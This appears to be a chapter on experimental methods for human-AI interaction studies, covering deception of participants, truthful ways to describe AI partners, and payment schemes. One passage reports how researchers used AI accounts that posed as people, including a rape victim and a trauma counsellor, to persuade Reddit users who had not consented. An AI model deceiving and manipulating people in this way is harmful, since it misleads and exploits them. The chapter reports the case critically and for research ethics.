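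Suspicious participants also behaved differently. They conformed less than the others in 10 of 14 conformity studies and did not conform more in any. Independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less conformist, so this doesn't prove that suspicion changed anyone's behaviour. Experiments in which researchers created the suspicion are better evidence. People who learned that they would be deceived, or what the study was really about, generally behaved differently. People who heard only that deception was possible mostly behaved as they would have otherwise, perhaps because they already assumed it.

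Ortmann and Hertwig found much less evidence of reputational spillover, where people become suspicious because of deception they have only heard about. They suggest that spillover is hard to measure, and that psychologists may have avoided it by recruiting students new to psychology. In one survey, 93% of 242 American psychology departments recruited from introductory courses. People who had been deceived themselves did expect more deception. In one study, participants who learned in the debriefing that the researchers had deceived them said they would be more suspicious in future than those who never found out. Debriefing, which makes deception ethically acceptable to psychologists, therefore also teaches participants to distrust instructions.

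*To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) tests the economists' fear most directly, and is especially relevant here because the lie was about whether the partner was human. At a Berkeley laboratory with a no-deception rule, 261 people played a trust game. One player had $20 and could send any part of it to a partner, the researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In half of the ten sessions, participants played with each other. In the other half, each participant played with a computer program modelled on earlier participants but believed the partner was human. The deceived participants learned the truth while waiting to be paid. Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation to a seemingly unrelated study by a different researcher.

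Of the participants who had not been deceived, 58% came back, compared with 51% of those who had been. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out effects ranging from a slight rise in the return rate to a fall of almost 20 percentage points. Among women, the return rate was 66% without deception and 43% with it, a difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Among men, the return rate was higher with deception (65%, compared with 48% without it), but the evidence for this difference is weaker. As a result, women made up 65% of the returning participants who had not been deceived, but only about half of those who had been. Deception can therefore change the makeup of a subject pool even if it hardly changes its size.

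Those who returned played a dictator game, chose between lotteries and played a prisoner's dilemma. Jamison and colleagues expected deceived participants to be less generous and less cooperative because they would suspect that their partner was a computer again, but overall they were not. They kept $14.92 out of $20 in the dictator game, compared with $14.58 for the others, and 68% of them defected in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 65%. The clearest difference was in the lotteries, where about 14% of deceived participants (nine people) made inconsistent choices, compared with 3% of the others (two people). Jamison and colleagues suggest that the deceived participants no longer took the task seriously, but the more careful among them may simply not have returned. When the researchers showed their results to psychologists and economists, both groups thought the data supported what they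 already believed.

Two later projects found less cause for concern. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, tested direct and indirect exposure to deception in separate experiments and found that neither significantly affected the validity of results. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* summarises a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, who recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools. Past deception did not predict suspicion, and suspicious participants behaved much like trusting ones in games about dividing money. But Krasnow and colleagues did not control who had been deceived in the past. If some people stop volunteering after a bad experience, as the women in Berkeley seem to have done, a survey of current volunteers will miss them.

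In these studies, a single lie appears to have small effects on participants' later behaviour in money games, and its effect on who returns is uncertain. This evidence doesn't support the claim that one lie ruins a subject pool. But these studies provide little evidence about the case that matters most here, in which participants doubt whether their partner is human and the experiment is about that question.

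### Weighing costs and benefits

Gneezy thinks some of the reasons for the ban no longer hold. A laboratory can build a reputation for honesty, but someone who does dozens of online studies for economists, psychologists and marketing researchers can't easily tell whose rules apply. He therefore proposes a "split-personality" approach. Physical economics laboratories would keep the strict ban and run the experiments that need the most control, such as those on generosity. Online, researchers would weigh the drawbacks of deception against its benefits. They could mislead participants to some extent but could not tell them anything false. He considers coordination games, which would include Overcooked, suitable for online work. He also likes van de Ven's suggestion of an online platform with strict rules that every participant knows.

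Gneezy is right that the ban protects less than economists tend to assume. In the survey by Charness and colleagues, only 27% of students knew that their laboratory had a no-deception policy, and a rule that most participants don't know about can't do much to make them trust the instructions. But Gneezy overstates one piece of evidence against his position when he writes that significantly fewer people returned after Jamison and colleagues deceived them. The overall difference was not significant. Only some groups were significantly less likely to return, such as women and participants who had received little from their partner in the game.

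His case for looser rules online is weaker than it looks. It assumes that online participants already distrust researchers, yet in Krasnow and colleagues' study they were the least likely to say they had been suspicious. If they do distrust researchers, another deception adds little harm, but it is also less useful because they are less likely to believe it.

Coordination games are also poor candidates for relaxing the rules on deception if the deception concerns the partner, because coordination depends on what each player expects the other to do. Gneezy chose these games because researchers have less need to control how much players care about each other's earnings, which is true of Overcooked, where both players get the same score. But a player who thinks the other cook is a person may leave an onion on the counter as a hint and wait for them to act on it, so a misleading description of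 the partner could change the behaviour that the researchers want to measure.

The other difficulty is that the researchers who judge whether deception is worthwhile enjoy its benefits while others bear much of the harm, which Ortmann and Hertwig describe as a moral hazard. Psychology's code treats deception as a last resort, but Ortmann and Hertwig conservatively estimate that a third of the studies in the field's leading social psychology journal in the 1990s used it. Hilbig and Thielmann found almost the same share, 35%, in their collection, and judged that many of those studies had honest alternatives. The best part of Gneezy's proposal is that its rule against outright lies would be easier to enforce than a general appeal to weigh harms and benefits.

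The decision is easy for the team with agents A and B. Both partners are AIs, so the team would gain nothing by passing either off as human.

### Simulated AIs and overstated accuracy

In many human-computer interaction studies, participants believe they are seeing a machine's answers, but the researchers wrote the answers in advance or a hidden person produces them. Researchers call this a simulated AI, or a "Wizard of Oz" design when a person plays the machine. Collins describes a study in which Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended the right ingredient 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues wrote that they did not train a real model because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error the AI would make".

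Researchers have a serious reason to deceive participants. To learn how people respond to a partner that is wrong a quarter of the time, they need one that errs at that rate and in ways they choose. But the results apply to real AI only if participants believed what they were told about the partner and if the invented mistakes resemble those of real systems. Collins observes that researchers rarely test either assumption.

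Other studies use a real AI but describe it falsely. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether people rely less on an AI's mistaken advice when they have more time to think. They had 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predict whether students would pass a course, with help from a statistical model. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data. To make the claim believable, they picked 15 practice cases on which the model did perform that well. In the 36 cases that followed, they reversed eight correct predictions, so the advice participants saw was right only 58.3% of the time.

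Participants rejected the reversed advice in 48% of cases when they had 10 seconds and in 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the reliance on bad advice as anchoring, a bias in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. They defend the inflated accuracy figure by arguing that real models also do worse on new data than advertised. Collins objects that people who were told an AI is 85% accurate, and saw it perform that well, have good reason to trust it, so their reliance on it is not clearly a bias.

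His objection is convincing about the word "bias", but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between time limits. Every participant heard the same false figure and worked under all four time limits in random order, so the figure can't explain why people corrected more errors when they had longer. The false figure does make the percentages hard to apply elsewhere. People who had heard the true figure might have rejected more of the bad advice from the start, and extra time might then have mattered less.

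The study also shows the limits of a rule against lying. Rastogi and colleagues could have truthfully said that the model was right in 85% of the practice cases, and participants would have been just as misled. Logg and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. One group received advice from "an algorithm" and another received the average guess of earlier participants. The advice was identical because the algorithm only took the average. Logg and colleagues say that this let them avoid deception, but Collins doubts it, since most people hear "algorithm" and imagine something more sophisticated. If he is right, the weight study measured how people respond to an imagined algorithm.

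### Whether language models have removed the excuse

Researchers used to justify simulating an AI by saying they couldn't build one, although some did. Collins praises Lai and colleagues, who trained a real model to flag abusive comments and highlight the words behind each decision. Today a language model can give advice, explain it or play a simple game with almost no preparation, and Collins concludes that the technical excuse has weakened. In Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, for example, the AI partner was an actual chatbot.

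Researchers may still want to simulate an AI so that they can control how often it is wrong, which was the reason Buçinca and colleagues gave. They can't tell a language model to be wrong in exactly a quarter of cases and expect realistic mistakes. But they can collect its answers to several hundred questions in advance, select a set in which 75% are correct, and tell participants that an AI wrote the answers and the researchers chose which ones to show. The mistakes are then genuine and their frequency is fixed. This doesn't work when the AI has to respond to what the participant does, as in Overcooked, but there researchers can use a scripted program and describe it as one. Simulation is still defensible for studying systems that don't exist yet, but no longer for advice on pictures of meals, which existing models can give.

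Language models have also made it easier to pass off an AI as a person. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, according to The Decoder. The accounts received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment or had agreed to take part, a practice that students in the survey rated as the most deceptive. The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance justified breaking the forum's rules. The university at first called the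 risks minimal and declined to block publication, but later said that the results would not be published. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Retraction Watch learned that the team had not followed all of its ethics committee's recommendations. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. Such a test can't show whether an AI changes minds in a live argument, but researchers could help answer that question with volunteers who agree to debate partners that may be human or AI.

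## Telling participants the truth about their partner

Researchers who rule out lying still have to decide how to describe the partner, and the description can change the result. Suppose people cooperate less after reading "your partner is an AI". They may be reacting to the words or to the AI's moves, which can differ from a person's. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) call the effect of the description an information effect and the effect of the partner's play an opponent effect. An opponent effect is specific to the program used, while an information effect may reappear whenever people read the same description.

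The obvious way to separate the effect of a partner's label from the effect of its behavior is to lie about the label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), people bargained online in groups of three over how to split 12 points. The screen labelled some players "AI", although every player was a person. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than the others. The researchers assigned the labels and nobody saw their own, so the gap must come from how people treated players they believed were AIs.

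An experiment that doesn't deceive participants can't tell them that a human partner is an AI. If it only compares people who know they are playing with a person to people who know they are playing with an AI, it can't separate the effect of what participants believe about their partner from the effect of how the partner behaves.

### An auction with only true statements

Ferraz and Houf separated the effects in a competitive game without lying to participants. They recruited 1,395 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and formed 1,033 pairs, some of two people and some of a person and an AI. Each pair played 30 rounds of an auction for a prize of 100 points. Either player could raise the highest bid by 5 points at any moment, and only the player who was behind could give up. Both players then paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

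Under these rules, the price can climb well past the value of the prize. If the bids stand at 100 and 95, the player who is behind loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces the same choice. The main outcome was each pair's average closing price.

The opponent was a person, an AI trained to imitate people (AI-Imitate) or an AI trained to play optimally (AI-Optimal). Before starting, each participant read one of nine descriptions of their opponent. The table shows the number of pairs for each combination of description and actual opponent.

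| Description | Faced a human | Faced AI-Imitate | Faced AI-Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| "a human" | 206 | – | – |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | – | 52 | – |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | – | – | 55 |
| Human or AI-Imitate, 50/50 | 28 | 59 | – |
| Human or AI-Optimal, 50/50 | 27 | – | 59 |
| AI-Imitate or AI-Optimal, 50/50 | – | 54 | 55 |
| Human or unspecified AI, 50/50 | 52 | 60 | 58 |
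| "an AI" | – | 55 | 53 |

Participants read that they had a 50/50 chance of facing either type of opponent, which was true. People who read the same description could therefore face different types.

The empty cells are combinations that would have required a lie, so no one who read "a human" faced an AI. Of the pairs that faced AI-Imitate, 59 had read that the opponent was a human or AI-Imitate, and 52 had read only about an AI trained to imitate humans. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of mentioning a human when the opponent is actually an AI. Comparing groups along a row, such as the 49, 56 and 55 pairs that read "an opponent", shows the effect of the opponent when the description stays the same.

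A regression combines all these comparisons:

price = α + β₁(faced AI-Imitate) + β₂(faced AI-Optimal) + γ₁(human mentioned) + γ₂(AI-Imitate mentioned) + γ₃(AI-Optimal mentioned) + γ₄(unspecified AI mentioned) + ε

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true of the pair and 0 if not. The constant α is the price for pairs who read "an opponent" and faced a human, the β terms are opponent effects, the γ terms are information effects, and ε is what the model doesn't explain. Ferraz and Houf estimated the equation for the median pair because 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize and would have distorted a mean.

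### What the words and the opponents changed

The median price was 56.2 points for pairs who read "an opponent" and faced a human. Mentioning a human raised the median price by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3), and mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points (1.8 to 15.8). Actually facing either agent lowered the median price by 9.3 points.

According to the model, pairs who read "a human" and faced one reach 62.9 points, and pairs who read "AI trained to play optimally" and faced that agent reach 38.1. Of the 24.8-point difference, the description accounts for 15.5 points and the agent's play for 9.3. Researchers who ran only these two truthful conditions would probably have attributed much of the difference to the wrong cause.

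Neither the unspecified label "an AI" nor the description of an AI trained to imitate humans had a detectable effect. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of a description matters, not the distinction between human and machine. That may be too strong, because the estimate for "an AI" was −3.2 points (p = 0.28), which implies a confidence interval from about −9 to +3. The label could therefore have had an effect as large as that of the optimising AI.

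The effect of playing against an AI agent instead of a person reversed during the session. In the first round, the median price was about 75 points against an agent and 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices against agents had fallen below those between people and stayed lower. Researchers who ran only one round would have concluded that AI opponents raise prices.

The outcome closest to cooperation was whether both players finished with positive earnings, which usually requires them to keep bids low and take turns winning. This happened in 14.9% of human pairs and 5.1% of pairs with an agent. The agents had few examples of this outcome to learn from, since only 28 of the 206 human pairs in their training data had achieved it. Ferraz and Houf rightly treat this result as a property of their agents.

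### Limits of the design

The main weakness is that each session used only one description. The sessions that offered an even chance between two types randomised the opponent but not the description. The information effects therefore come from comparing sessions held up to six weeks apart. The session for "a human" ran before all the others because its data was needed to train the agents. Ferraz and Houf acknowledge that other differences between sessions could have affected the results, although the study listing, eligibility rules and pay were the same throughout. Future studies could avoid this problem by randomising descriptions within each session.

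The regression also treats "a human" and "a human or an AI" as the same mention of a human, although the second means only an even chance of a human opponent. And it assumes that a description has the same effect whether the opponent is a human or an agent. The effect on the price could well be larger in human pairs, because both players read the description, while only one does in a pair with an agent.

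### Other truthful devices

Researchers can also keep the partner's behaviour the same by replaying human choices. Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015), in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions*, ran auctions in which each of three bidders submitted one sealed bid. A week later, new participants competed against computer bidders that repeated the earlier human bids. Because the opponents' bids were identical, the researchers could attribute differences in bidding or heart rate to participants knowing that their opponents were computers. This works because nobody in a sealed-bid auction reacts to anyone else's bid. It would not work in Overcooked, where a replayed cook could not react to the participant and would walk into them or carry onions to a full pot.

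A program that reproduces the general pattern of human choices is more flexible than a recording. Alekseev and Strobel describe an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel in which a computer decided for a passive player, making each choice as often as earlier participants had. Participants knew this but didn't know the frequencies. But people who know a computer copies human choices may see it as partly human, which would weaken the contrast with a human partner.

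Researchers can also present several scenarios, only one of which is real, and pay participants only for that one. Bardsley (2001) calls this design a Conditional Information Lottery in *Control Without Deception*. Participants know that some scenarios are fictitious but can't tell which, so they have a reason to treat each one as if it might count. Bardsley used the design to study how people respond to others' contributions to a shared fund, and got results similar to those of an earlier study that had used deception. Gneezy describes a related design by Eckel and Wilson, who told participants that they would play with both real and simulated players but earn money only from the real ones.

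Researchers could also fill the empty cells in the auction table this way, by letting a participant read "a human" and then play with an AI, provided the participant knew that the description might be fictitious. But if only one description in five is true, people may not take any of them very seriously. The method is also easier to use with single decisions than with a long live game.

Researchers can also wait until after play to tell participants who their partner was, as the Hanabi study with the cooperativity questionnaires did. This is truthful only if nothing said earlier was false. *Who are you?* (2026) tested whether an AI could impersonate a particular person better than a human could. It also revealed the AI at the end, but it had told two participants that they were playing together when each was in a separate game. An honest version would say at the start, "Your partner may be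 a person or an AI, and we will tell you which at the end."

Researchers can also say that the partner is an algorithm but withhold its name, rules or skill. In the assembly-line experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, workers knew an algorithm was on their team and could watch it work, but they did not know that its speed matched the human average. Gogoll and Uhl studied whether people would delegate a task to an algorithm, and let participants see a sample of algorithm and human results before choosing. Withholding such details is usually harmless if participants can see what matters to their decision.

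### When a true statement misleads

In their weight-guessing study, Logg and colleagues called an average "an algorithm" and told one group that it "ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study". In a later experiment, participants predicted how attractive someone would find another person. One group read only that an algorithm had estimated this, while the comparison group read that 48 people had made the estimates. As Collins points out, both wordings are technically true. The wording in the attractiveness task is more misleading, though, because it leaves out that the estimates came from people, which is what the comparison was about.

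Ferraz and Houf's wording has a similar problem. They defend "AI trained to play optimally" as an accurate description of the training's aim, and don't claim that the agent played optimally. But participants probably took the phrase to describe the agent's skill. The agent won 49.9% of its rounds and ended with a median balance of −85 points, only slightly better than the imitating agent's −102, although its average balance was much better. The experiment shows how people respond to the phrase, but some participants may have bid less because they imagined a stronger opponent than the one they faced.

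Researchers can test a wording by asking a few people outside the study to read it and describe what they think the partner is and how well it plays. If most of them describe a partner that doesn't exist, the wording is misleading even if every statement in it is true.

Differences in wording also make studies hard to compare. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review of whether people enjoy playing against humans more than against computers, found eight studies that called the opponent a "computer" and three that called it "AI". Most gave no details of how the opponent worked. If descriptions can change behaviour as much as they did in the auction, differences in instructions may explain some of the disagreement between such studies.

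### Checking what participants understood and believed

A comprehension check tests whether participants know the rules and what the instructions said. Ferraz and Houf's participants had to correctly answer questions about scoring before the auction. Godazgar and colleagues gave a similar quiz and asked participants which opponents were labelled AI, both just before play and at the end. Only 2.6% of those who joined a group failed the final check. Plain, concrete wording helps with such checks. Gneezy reports a study by Enke and colleagues in which about 20% of people solved a logic puzzle about cards and colours, but about 60% solved a version about the drinking age in a bar.

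Participants can pass a comprehension check without believing the instructions, so researchers need to ask separately whether they believe them. After the auction, Ferraz and Houf offered participants £0.15 for correctly guessing whether they had faced a human or an AI. Even among those told that their opponent was definitely human, 61.4% guessed AI. Telling participants the truth evidently didn't ensure that they believed it, although the question itself may have encouraged doubt, because participants who have already been told the answer may wonder why the researchers would pay for it.

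The guesses are also weak evidence of whether people could recognise the agents, because most participants guessed AI whether they had faced an agent (about 90%) or a human (67%).

Godazgar and colleagues, who did lie to participants, found that only 9.2% said they had doubted the AI labels. By design, about a quarter of participants saw no opponent labelled as AI, so the share among the rest was probably nearer 12%. This doesn't show that people believe lies more readily than the truth, because admitting doubt is different from making a paid guess, and people often hide their suspicions from researchers.

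Asking participants before play what they believe about their partner draws attention to the partner's identity, but answers given afterwards also reflect how the partner played. One solution is to ask a randomly chosen minority before play and everyone else after it, then check whether the early question changed behaviour.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

An experimenter demand effect occurs when participants work out what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. Someone who reads "you will now play with our new, more cooperative AI" knows which agent is supposed to do better. The risk is greater when each participant meets several conditions, because they can compare them and guess the purpose. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, each participant read only one description and had nothing to compare it with. Godazgar and colleagues' participants saw their opponents' labels throughout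 and had to identify them just before play, which may have made the labels seem more important than they would elsewhere.

Wording can also affect behavior. Gneezy cites a trust game in which people were more trusting and more trustworthy when the instructions called the players "partners" instead of "opponents". Participants may have taken the word as a hint about how to behave, or it may have changed what they expected of each other. Either way, researchers should use the same word in every condition.

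In Overcooked, demand effects threaten ratings more than scores. Participants who want to please the researchers can easily rate the new agent higher, but they can't easily deliver more soup with it if they are already playing as well as they can.

### Instructions for agents A and B

Both partners in the running example are AIs, so the team only needs to describe them in the same true words. Any difference between A and B is then an opponent effect, which is what the team wants to measure. If each participant plays with both agents, the instructions could read:

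> You will play a cooking game with an AI, a computer program that researchers trained to play this game. The AI controls the cook in the green hat, and you control the cook in the blue hat. No other person takes part in your games. You will play with two different AIs. The screen will tell you when the AI changes. Neither AI learns from your games. In one extra game, the cook in the green hat will stand still the whole time. We will tell you before that game starts.

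The team should include the sentence about learning only if it is true of both agents. The instructions leave out which agent is new and how each was trained. If the team had trained only A to work with unfamiliar partners, saying so would be honest, but the comparison would then include the effect of telling participants about the training. A simulated waiting room would contradict the statement that nobody else takes part.

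Before the first game, participants state who controls the cook in the green hat and how many points a soup earns. Anyone who gets either answer wrong rereads the instructions and tries again. After the games and the ratings, participants describe in their own words what they think the study was about. In the last question, they report whether they ever thought, while playing, that a person controlled the other cook.

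The team might later want to know whether people play differently with A when they think it could be a person. One group of 100 would read that the partner is an AI and then play with A. Another group of 200 would read that the partner is equally likely to be a person or an AI. Half of them would play with A and the other half with each other. The team would then compare the two sets of 100 people who played with A, who differ only in what they read. This design needs 100 more participants than one that lied about the partner. The comparison shows the effect of thinking that the partner might be a person, which could be smaller than the effect of being sure of it.

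## Paying participants so that their choices count

An Overcooked agent trains to deliver as much soup as possible, but the person playing with it may want to finish quickly, try out the controls or see what happens when they block the other cook. Researchers can use pay to give everyone the same goal, a method economists call induced value.

### When money gives people a known goal

In 1976, Vernon Smith set out the conditions for paying participants so that their choices count, which Gneezy lists as monotonicity, salience and dominance. Monotonicity means that participants always prefer more of the reward to less. Salience means that the reward depends on what they do, in a way they understand. Dominance means that the reward outweighs their other motives during the session, such as boredom or curiosity.

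Money satisfies monotonicity better than points do, because Smith thought people soon stop wanting more points. A fixed fee fails salience, because participants earn the same however they play. Dominance is the hardest condition to check in Overcooked, because researchers can set the value of a soup but not the effort it takes to make one. Ten cents may be enough for someone who enjoys the game but not for someone whose fingers are tired by the fifteenth episode.

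In a social dilemma, researchers wouldn't want full dominance, where money outweighs every other motive. They would then learn nothing about people's concern for their partner, which, as Gneezy notes, is often what they want to measure. But participants still need to be paid so that cooperating costs them something. In the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction, a participant who cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up 7 points, which is a sacrifice only if the points are worth money.

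A payment rule is incentive compatible if participants do best by acting on or truthfully reporting their preferences or beliefs. Paying for each soup delivered is enough to make participants who want money try to deliver soup. Researchers need a more elaborate rule to get participants to reveal which partner they prefer or what they expect a partner to do.

### What one more soup earns

To judge a payment schedule, it helps to work out how much a participant would earn from one more dish at each point in the session. This amount varies widely across published Overcooked studies. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, paid $4 plus 10 cents a dish. McDonald and Gonzalez, in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, paid a bonus of 3 cents a dish, up to $1.50. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot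 Human-AI Coordination*, paid 50 yuan plus 5 yuan for each layout on which the participant reached a set goal. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11.

| Schedule | What one more soup earns |
|---|---|
| 10 cents a dish | 10 cents, throughout the session |
| 3 cents a dish, capped at $1.50 | 3 cents up to the 50th dish, then nothing |
| 5 yuan for reaching a target | 5 yuan if this soup reaches the target, otherwise nothing |
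| Flat $11 | Nothing |

Only the first schedule rewards every soup. The bonus in that study averaged $6.74 for about 67 dishes over 20 one-minute episodes, so more than 60% of a typical participant's earnings depended on how the pair played.

The cap of $1.50 takes effect after 50 dishes, so the best pairs are the first to stop earning money for each dish. A pair that delivers five dishes per episode reaches the cap at the end of the tenth episode and earns nothing more in the other ten. A pair that delivers two per episode finishes the session with 40 dishes and never reaches the cap.

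This is a problem when researchers compare agents. Suppose half the participants play 20 episodes with agent A and half with agent B, and pairs deliver six dishes per episode with A and four with B. Pairs with A reach the cap during the ninth episode and play the last 11 without pay, while pairs with B reach it during the thirteenth and play the last seven without pay. If people slow down when they stop earning, they do so for longer with the better agent, which shrinks the measured difference between the agents. McDonald and Gonzalez ran their study to demonstrate software, not to compare agents, but a team that copied their schedule for a comparison would have this problem.

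A target can have the same effect within a single episode. If participants earn a bonus for delivering five soups, a participant with a good agent may reach the target early and then relax, while one with a weaker agent has to work until the end. A target of ten soups might be out of reach with either agent, so nobody has a financial reason to try. Near the target, a single soup is worth the whole bonus, so participants may stop experimenting and stick to what has worked.

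Researchers also have to make clear which deliveries earn the participant money. The people who took over deliveries from the agent in McDonald and Gonzalez's study may have thought that 3 cents "per dish delivered" covered only the dishes they carried to the counter themselves, which would have given them a financial reason to take over. In a common-payoff game, researchers should pay participants for every soup the pair delivers and tell them that their pay doesn't depend on who delivers it.

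Flat fees are common. The Overcooked study in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gave each participant a $10 gift card for about an hour. The study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) paid $10.33 for about 40 minutes and warned that the researchers might reject submissions from people who were consistently unable to score. That warning gives people a reason to deliver some soup, but not to deliver more.

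Participants paid a flat fee earn nothing extra for effort, so they may try harder with a partner they enjoy. The score then partly measures how likeable the agent is, even if everyone plays with all the agents. A higher fee is unlikely to solve this. In an experiment by Gneezy and List, people worked harder after an unexpected pay rise, but the effect faded.

### Paying for every round or for one

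Researchers can pay for every episode, or draw one at random and pay only for that. Drawing one allows higher stakes on the same budget. In a session of 20 episodes, paying 10 cents a soup in every episode costs the same on average as paying $2 a soup in one random episode. Drawing one also prevents participants from easing off once they have earned enough, because they don't know which episode will count.

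Paying for one randomly drawn response suits experiments made up of separate judgements. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used this method in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the data-generating process (DGP) is an AI that gives advice. They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21, once before and once after participants saw the AI's recommendation. They then drew one of each participant's 320 reports to determine whether that participant won a $6 bonus.

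*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) classifies such draws as luck-based bonuses and advises caution because they may discourage people who perform well. "Luck-based" is a little misleading, because a better answer still raises the expected payment. But the payment rule can affect what people choose. In an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, cited by Gneezy, people faced identical choices between risks under nine payment rules, and their apparent attitudes to risk differed substantially between rules.

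In repeated games with a random ending, paying for one round can change which strategy earns more. For example, a participant might play the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction against a partner who plays grim trigger, with a 50% chance of another round after each one. A supergame then lasts two rounds on average. If researchers pay for every round, a participant who always cooperates expects 2 × 30 = 60 points. One who always defects expects 37 points from the first round and 17 from later rounds, which average one per supergame, for a total of 54, so cooperating earns more.

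If the researchers pay for only one randomly drawn round of the supergame, the cooperator gets 30 points whichever round they draw. The defector gets 37 if they draw the first round and 17 otherwise, which averages 17 + 20 × (the chance of drawing the first round). This chance is 1 if the supergame lasts one round, 1/2 if it lasts two and 1/3 if it lasts three. Its average, weighted by how often each length occurs, is about 0.69. The defector therefore expects 17 + 20 × 0.69 = 30.8 points, slightly more than the cooperator.

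The partner can punish defection only in later rounds, and the longer a supergame runs, the less likely each round is to be the one that is paid. Paying for only one round therefore raises the threshold for cooperation to be profitable, from a 0.35 chance of another round to about 0.55. At the 0.8 chance that Anwar and Georgalos used, cooperation is profitable under either payment rule, so the problem mainly affects experiments with short supergames. Researchers can avoid it by randomly drawing a whole supergame and paying for all its rounds, which leaves the balance between present and future rounds unchanged.

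Paying for one randomly drawn round can also discourage turn-taking, even when the number of rounds is fixed. Two players who take turns winning a prize earn about the same amount if every round is paid. If only one round is paid, one player gets the prize and the other gets nothing, which people who dislike risk may want to avoid.

Neither problem arises in Overcooked with a fixed number of episodes, because both players share every score. Still, paying for the soups from all episodes is easier to explain than a random draw, and participants can see their earnings grow.

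### Letting participants choose a partner for money

Many studies ask people which agent they preferred. In *CooT* (2025), 36 participants ranked the agents after each round. Strouse and colleagues asked participants after every two episodes which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly, but the bonus depended on dishes, not on these answers.

A paid final game can reward participants for ranking their partners truthfully. Participants rank all the partners they have played with. The researchers then draw two of them at random, and the one the participant ranked higher joins the final game. A truthful ranking gives the participant the partner they prefer, whichever two the researchers draw. Any other ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order, and if the researchers draw that pair, the participant gets the partner they like less.

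When participants rank more than two agents, drawing two at random and using the higher-ranked one as the partner gives them a reason to order the whole list carefully. If the top-ranked agent always joined the final game, the order of the rest wouldn't matter. With four agents there are six possible pairs, so the order of the bottom two decides the partner one time in six.

If researchers pay a fixed amount for the final game instead of an amount per soup, the ranking depends less on expected earnings and more on how pleasant the agent is, although some participants will still want a partner who lets them rest. Researchers should exclude the final game from the main comparison of scores because participants chose their partner for that game.

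To measure how strongly people prefer partner A to partner B, researchers could offer a list of choices, such as A at 10 cents a soup or B at 11 cents, then A at 10 cents or B at 12 cents. The pay at which a participant switches to B would show how much extra they need to accept B. But Gneezy reports that with similar lists for measuring attitudes to risk, some participants, and often many, switch back and forth, which suggests that they don't understand the task. One experiment found no significant difference between men and women with such a list, but women were clearly more cautious when each person made only one of the ten choices. A single choice between partners gives less information, but participants are more likely to understand it.

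Unpaid answers can still be useful. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered similar numbers of dishes with two of the agents but significantly preferred one of them. Gneezy argues that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. He cites a review of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, in which the median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35. By this reasoning, an unpaid question may be enough to find out which agent people prefer, but it is a poor guide to how much they would give up to play with that agent.

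### Paying for honest beliefs

Researchers may also want to know what participants expect, such as how likely they think their partner is to cooperate in the first round. Paying a small prize for a correct yes-or-no guess, as Ferraz and Houf did, only shows which outcome a person considers more likely, because someone who is 55% sure gives the same answer as someone who is 95% sure.

Under the binarized scoring rule, the participant reports an exact probability q that the partner will cooperate. If the partner cooperates, the participant wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If not, the probability of winning is 1 − q². A higher q therefore raises the chance of winning if the partner cooperates and lowers it otherwise.

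Suppose the participant really believes that the probability is p. Their overall chance of winning is then

1 − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the bracket gives q² − 2pq + p, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The participant can't change p(1 − p), but can reduce (q − p)² to zero by reporting q = p. Someone who is 70% sure has a 79% chance of winning if they report 70%, 75% if they report 50%, and 70% if they report 100%.

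"Binarized" means there are only two outcomes, winning the prize or not. If the score determined an amount of money instead, cautious people could report something closer to 50% to make their payment more predictable. With a single fixed prize, anyone who wants it should maximise the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

In practice, many people misreport under this rule. Gneezy describes a test by Danz and colleagues in which participants knew the true probability, so the researchers could tell when a report was false. When participants saw detailed information about the incentives, over 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld those details.

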